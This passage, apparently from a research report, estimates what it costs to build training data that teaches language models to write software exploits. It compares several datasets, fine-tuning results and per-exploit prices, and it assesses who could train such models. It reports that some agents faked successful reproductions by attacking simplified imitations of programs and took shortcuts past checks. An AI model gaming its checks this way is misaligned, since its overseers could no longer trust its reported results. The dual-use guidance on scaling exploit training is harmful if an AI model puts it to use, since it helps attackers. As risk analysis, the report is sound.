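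Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on another model's attempts at these tasks. Its success rate on 190 recent CVEs rose from 5.3 to 35.8 per cent, higher than Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. The same system had produced both the training and the test tasks, which probably helped. But the model's score also rose more than fourfold on PatchEval, and from 12.5 to 31.3 per cent on Terminal Bench, a test of general command-line work. So it must have learned more than the format of the tasks, although some of the improvement could be in working as an agent rather than in security.

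These repair tasks already contain much of what an exploitation task needs, because a test that fails when a flaw is present has to demonstrate that flaw. Luo and colleagues report that their better tests try several ways of attacking it. Someone with a collection of these tasks could presumably ask a model to write the attack instead of the fix, but they would still need to check whether the attack does harm beyond demonstrating the flaw.

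### A cost estimate

CVE-Genie cost an average of $2.77 per CVE, including failures. The 841 attempts therefore cost about $2,330, or $5.44 for each of the 428 successes. At the same price and success rate, attempting all 26,617 CVEs in MoreFixes would cost about $74,000 and reproduce about 13,500 of them, nearly three times the number of rewritten exploits in the Cisco training set.

The real yield would probably be lower, because CVE-Genie worked on recent CVEs and the ARVO results show that old software is harder to build. There would also be costs for computers to run the software and people to check the results. The estimated price is still plausible, since the audit by Zhang and Chen, whose agent did similar work, cost less than $2 per label. Even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, a medium-sized company could afford it.

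But a reproduction only shows that the flaw is real. Wang and colleagues estimated the cost of running each model on ExploitGym, where success means running unauthorised code. The average cost per working exploit is the average cost per task multiplied by the 898 tasks, then divided by the number of successes.

| Model | Average cost per task | Exploits | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $34.55 | 120 | $259 |
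| GPT-5.4 | $25.43 | 54 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $3.40 | 7 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $9.02 | 12 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $21.76 | 15 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | $6.39 | 4 | $1,435 |

With GPT-5.5, the cheapest model here by this measure, a working exploit cost nearly 50 times as much as a CVE-Genie reproduction. At these prices, a set of 4,503 examples, the size of the Cisco set, would cost about $25,000 using CVE-Genie and $1.2 million using GPT-5.5.

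These prices are for tests with the main defences off. GPT-5.5 repeated only 21 of its exploits with the defences on, which works out to about $1,500 each, not counting the cost of the second round. That is still low compared with what people charge. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, says a new exploit that gives full control of V8 through an already known flaw earns a bounty of at least $10,000. The comparison is only rough, because the bounty covers a harder job than most of these tasks.

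The supply of suitable flaws is a tighter limit than money. GPT-5.5 exploited about one in seven of the ordinary programs in ExploitGym. If it did equally well on all 6,138 flaws in ARVO, it would produce about 840 working exploits, though the true number is probably lower because Wang and colleagues had filtered the ExploitGym programs. Some flaws allow only a crash, so spending more on them won't produce an exploit. A developer who used reinforcement learning wouldn't need finished exploits, but would have to pay for the model's failed attempts, and most attempts would fail at the start.

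Most buyers also couldn't use GPT-5.5 to write exploits at these prices, because OpenAI's default filters would block the attempts. Of the models in the table, only GLM-5.1 has open weights, and it was the most expensive per exploit. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far better at exploitation, so the price per exploit for outsiders has probably fallen a great deal since the May test, but nobody has published a figure.

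### Records of solved hacking exercises

After hacking competitions, many players publish write-ups of how they recovered the secret strings. The exercises often go offline, so a model can't practise on them. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by simulating the exercises without running any real software. It collected 6,188 write-ups and had DeepSeek-V3 play both a contestant who types commands and the computer that responds. Only the copy playing the computer could see the write-up, and it gave small hints when the contestant got stuck.

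The simulated contestants took wrong turns and recovered from them, which published solutions rarely show. The researchers kept a record only if the contestant eventually found the right string and another model judged the record consistent with the write-up. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 9,464 of these records. On three tests drawn from other competitions, its success rate rose from 22.0 to 33.4 per cent (from 71 to 108 of 323 exercises). More than a third of the additional successes were on exercises for high-school students. The model solved seven of the 40 professional exercises, up from two.

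The same team then tried records from real software. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 658 exercises that an automated system made runnable. Setting up one exercise by hand can take an expert up to an hour. Models solved 274 of the exercises, and keeping at most two records per exercise left only 486 for training. Qwen3-32B reached 31.9 per cent on the same tests, which was almost nine tenths of the gain with a twentieth as many records.

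Verified records may be better than simulated ones, or the first few hundred examples may produce most of the improvement whatever their quality, by teaching a model to operate the tools and keep going. In the Cyber-Zero experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model already tuned for software engineering solved none of the high-school exercises before the training and 46.2 per cent afterwards. This supports the second explanation, because a model that solves no easy exercises is probably failing at something more basic than security.

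Published solutions, or write-ups, were useful even when the software could be run. CTF-Dojo had write-ups for only 23 per cent of its exercises, but giving them to the models as hints raised success rates by as much as 64 per cent. CTF-Dojo removed the hints from the records before training. A shortage of published solutions can therefore slow the production of training data even when the finished data contain none.

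### Specialised models and commercial practice environments

The *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model, based on Qwen3-8B, that Alibaba's security laboratory trained using several of these methods. The laboratory first trained it on 5 billion tokens of security material, including proofs of concept and pairs of vulnerable and patched code. It then used about 300,000 examples for fine-tuning and 120,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, of which 70 per cent concerned security. Some of the training data came from simulated hacking exercises in the style of Cyber-Zero. In another part of the training, one model earned a reward for a successful attack in a sandbox, and an opposing model earned one for a working patch that stopped the attack.

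XekRung averaged 81.0 per cent on 15 security tests, 9 points more than Qwen3-8B, and lost less than 1 point on general tests. But none of the security tests requires an exploit. Twelve are multiple choice, and the other three involve classifying flaws, rating their severity or identifying attack techniques. Almost a quarter of the average gain comes from one test on which Qwen3-8B scored 37.6 per cent and the slightly larger Qwen3-14B scored 64.6, so the starting score may have been artificially low. The developers say they will report results on agent tasks with a larger model. For now, XekRung shows that a lot of security data can improve a small model's security knowledge, but its skill at exploitation is unknown.

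Other companies sell the practice tasks themselves. Bugcrowd says in the post announcing ExploitBench that it builds reinforcement learning environments for some of the leading AI labs, using real open-source flaws and exploits. Some tasks involve finding, triggering or patching a flaw. Others require the model to go beyond a crash and gain control of the program, the skill for which public examples are rarest. The company says that choosing suitable tasks and building automatic checks that a model can't cheat are harder than collecting vulnerable programs.

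Bugcrowd's post advertises a service and gives no prices, task counts or results. It also doesn't name customers, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit flaws. But if the description is accurate, developers have deliberately trained at least some leading models in exploitation, which makes those models' skill weaker evidence that general coding ability carries over to exploitation.

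Dahiya and colleagues propose to manufacture the failed attempts and other records they find missing from public data. They would run their testing system on deliberately vulnerable applications, with about 1,000 test cases per application, and turn the results into paired examples of attack and defence. They present the shortage as a reason to build specialised security models, which their company builds. They describe their own training set as having tens of thousands of examples in one place and hundreds of thousands in another.

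Their results suggest at least as strongly that detailed instructions can improve performance without new training data. In the main comparison, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 17 of 118 planted flaws by itself and 36 with extra security tools. It found 83 when it followed detailed testing procedures that the company had written, with no change to Claude's training. The company's own attack model did about as well as Claude, so the model's main advantage was that it didn't refuse. Some customers would value that, but it isn't evidence of greater skill. Records of failed attempts are probably scarce, since Zhuo and colleagues, at Amazon, also complain of too little training data. But Dahiya and colleagues don't compare a model trained with failed attempts to one trained without them, so their claim that such data is the main bottleneck is untested, and it favors their own product.

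### What limited the gpt-oss experiment

OpenAI has produced the strongest evidence that exploit data may not be enough. Before releasing the gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained the larger one on 264 hacking exercises. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the model's success rate on professional exercises rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. Neither this model nor o3 ever succeeded without hints on five simulated networks, where they had to link many steps into a complete attack. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety group concluded that the trained model did not reach the company's "High" level of cyber risk.

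Most failures came from mistakes in general agent work: the model misjudged how long its commands could run, used tools incorrectly, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on general agent tasks, so a few hundred hacking exercises added little. The original model never refused these tests, so refusals were not the problem. Web access hardly helped. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 per cent.

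That may explain why Zhuo and colleagues, whose models had more of the basics left to learn, got larger gains from similar exercises. OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful attempts, much as Zhuo and colleagues had done, and saw no improvement.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of training on a large collection of real flaws. OpenAI acknowledges that its training set was small and had no previously unknown flaws in real software. The exercises were strongest in cryptography puzzles, which have little to do with memory corruption. The result is also over a year old. Newer models are much better at the general agent work that limited gpt-oss, so they may be able to use security data that gpt-oss could not. Moonshot's comparison suggests this, since its model did better with the security data than without it.

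| Training material | Did the software run? | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 repair tasks, Luo and colleagues | Yes | Qwen3-32B | Recent CVEs repaired | 5.3% | 35.8% |
| 9,464 simulated records, Cyber-Zero | No | Qwen3-32B | Hacking exercises solved | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| 486 verified records, CTF-Dojo | Yes | Qwen3-32B | Hacking exercises solved | 22.0% | 31.9% |
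| 5 billion tokens, then about 420,000 examples and prompts, XekRung | Some of it | Qwen3-8B | Security tests, mostly multiple choice | 72.0% | 81.0% |
| 264 exercises, OpenAI | Yes | gpt-oss-120b | Professional hacking exercises solved | – | Within the margin of error |

None of these experiments measured whether models could produce working exploits against real software, so the cost of a training example is much better known than its effect on a model's ability to write exploits.

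### Crashes and fakes

The cheapest training data to manufacture cover triggering a bug, the part of exploitation that models already do best. Lee and Brumley call triggering a bug and exploiting it "fundamentally different tasks", and the cost estimate is consistent with that distinction. Even when given a triggering input, the best agent in ExploitGym failed on more than four fifths of the flaws.

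The difference is much smaller for web applications. Lee and Brumley describe an attack on a website as essentially a single step, which either reads the forbidden file or doesn't. A reproduction of such a flaw is already close to a working exploit, so CVE-Genie's prices are a fair guide to what an exploit would cost. But public exploits are also most common for SQL injection and similar web flaws. Manufactured data is therefore cheapest for web applications, where the public record is already fairly good, and most expensive for browsers and operating systems, where the record is poorest.

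Even web exploits need a running application with realistic accounts and data. *Ulysses* (2026) introduces 25 real web vulnerabilities, 11 of which have no public exploit, and counts one as exploited only if the attack works on the running application. CyberGym, which tests for crashes instead, has 1,507 tasks.

Manufactured data can also contain errors that are hard to notice. When CVE-Genie's agents couldn't install a program, they sometimes wrote a simplified imitation and attacked that instead. Pointing out the problem rarely helped, even after five rounds of feedback. Without the agents that review the others' work, the system genuinely reproduced only 8 CVEs instead of all 15, and the number of false reproductions rose. Qwen3-Coder-Next's developers had similar trouble with agents that took shortcuts, and had to filter out checks that didn't work. Luo and colleagues hide the tests from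 the agent that builds the software so it can't fake the expected result.

The simulated exercises have no such protection. In Cyber-Zero, an invented response from the simulated computer can lead to the right answer by a route that would fail on a real machine. Zhuo and colleagues say in their later work that synthetic records are hard to verify without running the software. Training on them risks teaching a model the plausible nonsense that already fills some AI-generated exploit repositories. In reinforcement learning, a model learns to produce fakes if a check accepts them, and it may get better at this faster than at the real task.

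### Who could do it

Exploit training data is cheap to produce. University researchers built CVE-Genie, and anyone with a few thousand dollars for model access could repeat a run of its size. A small company could also train a medium-sized model, since Dahiya and colleagues trained their 80-billion-parameter models on eight GPUs. But the published results suggest that such models are still far from being able to exploit a modern browser.

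Reinforcement learning on a leading open-weight model requires far more. OpenAI's worst case was an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, who could improve gpt-oss but not build an equivalent from scratch. Large technology companies and many governments fit that description, and a rich criminal group might if it could recruit the engineers. Intelligence agencies and exploit brokers have a further advantage because they already own some exploits that are not public.

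Developers can also train their models on the outputs of other companies' models, which is called distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) warned that China-based companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Even if filters keep exploits out of those outputs, a company could collect examples of general agent work this way and then add its own practice tasks.

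Most criminals have the easier option of waiting for the next good general model. On 22 June 2026, the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned about such models. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that frontier models will transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." It urges organisations to patch faster, replace unsupported systems and use AI in their own defence.

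Some coverage turned this into a warning about specialised models. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*, goes on to say that such models are "only months away". The statement doesn't mention specialised models, exploit data or fine-tuning. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* stays closer to the statement, reading it as a warning that the hacking abilities of restricted frontier models will become broadly available within the year, and notes that open models have usually followed the leaders by six to eight months. The agencies' text doesn't explicitly predict public release either, but events have since fitted that reading. Less than five months after the statement, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general model from which Moonshot had deliberately removed security data.
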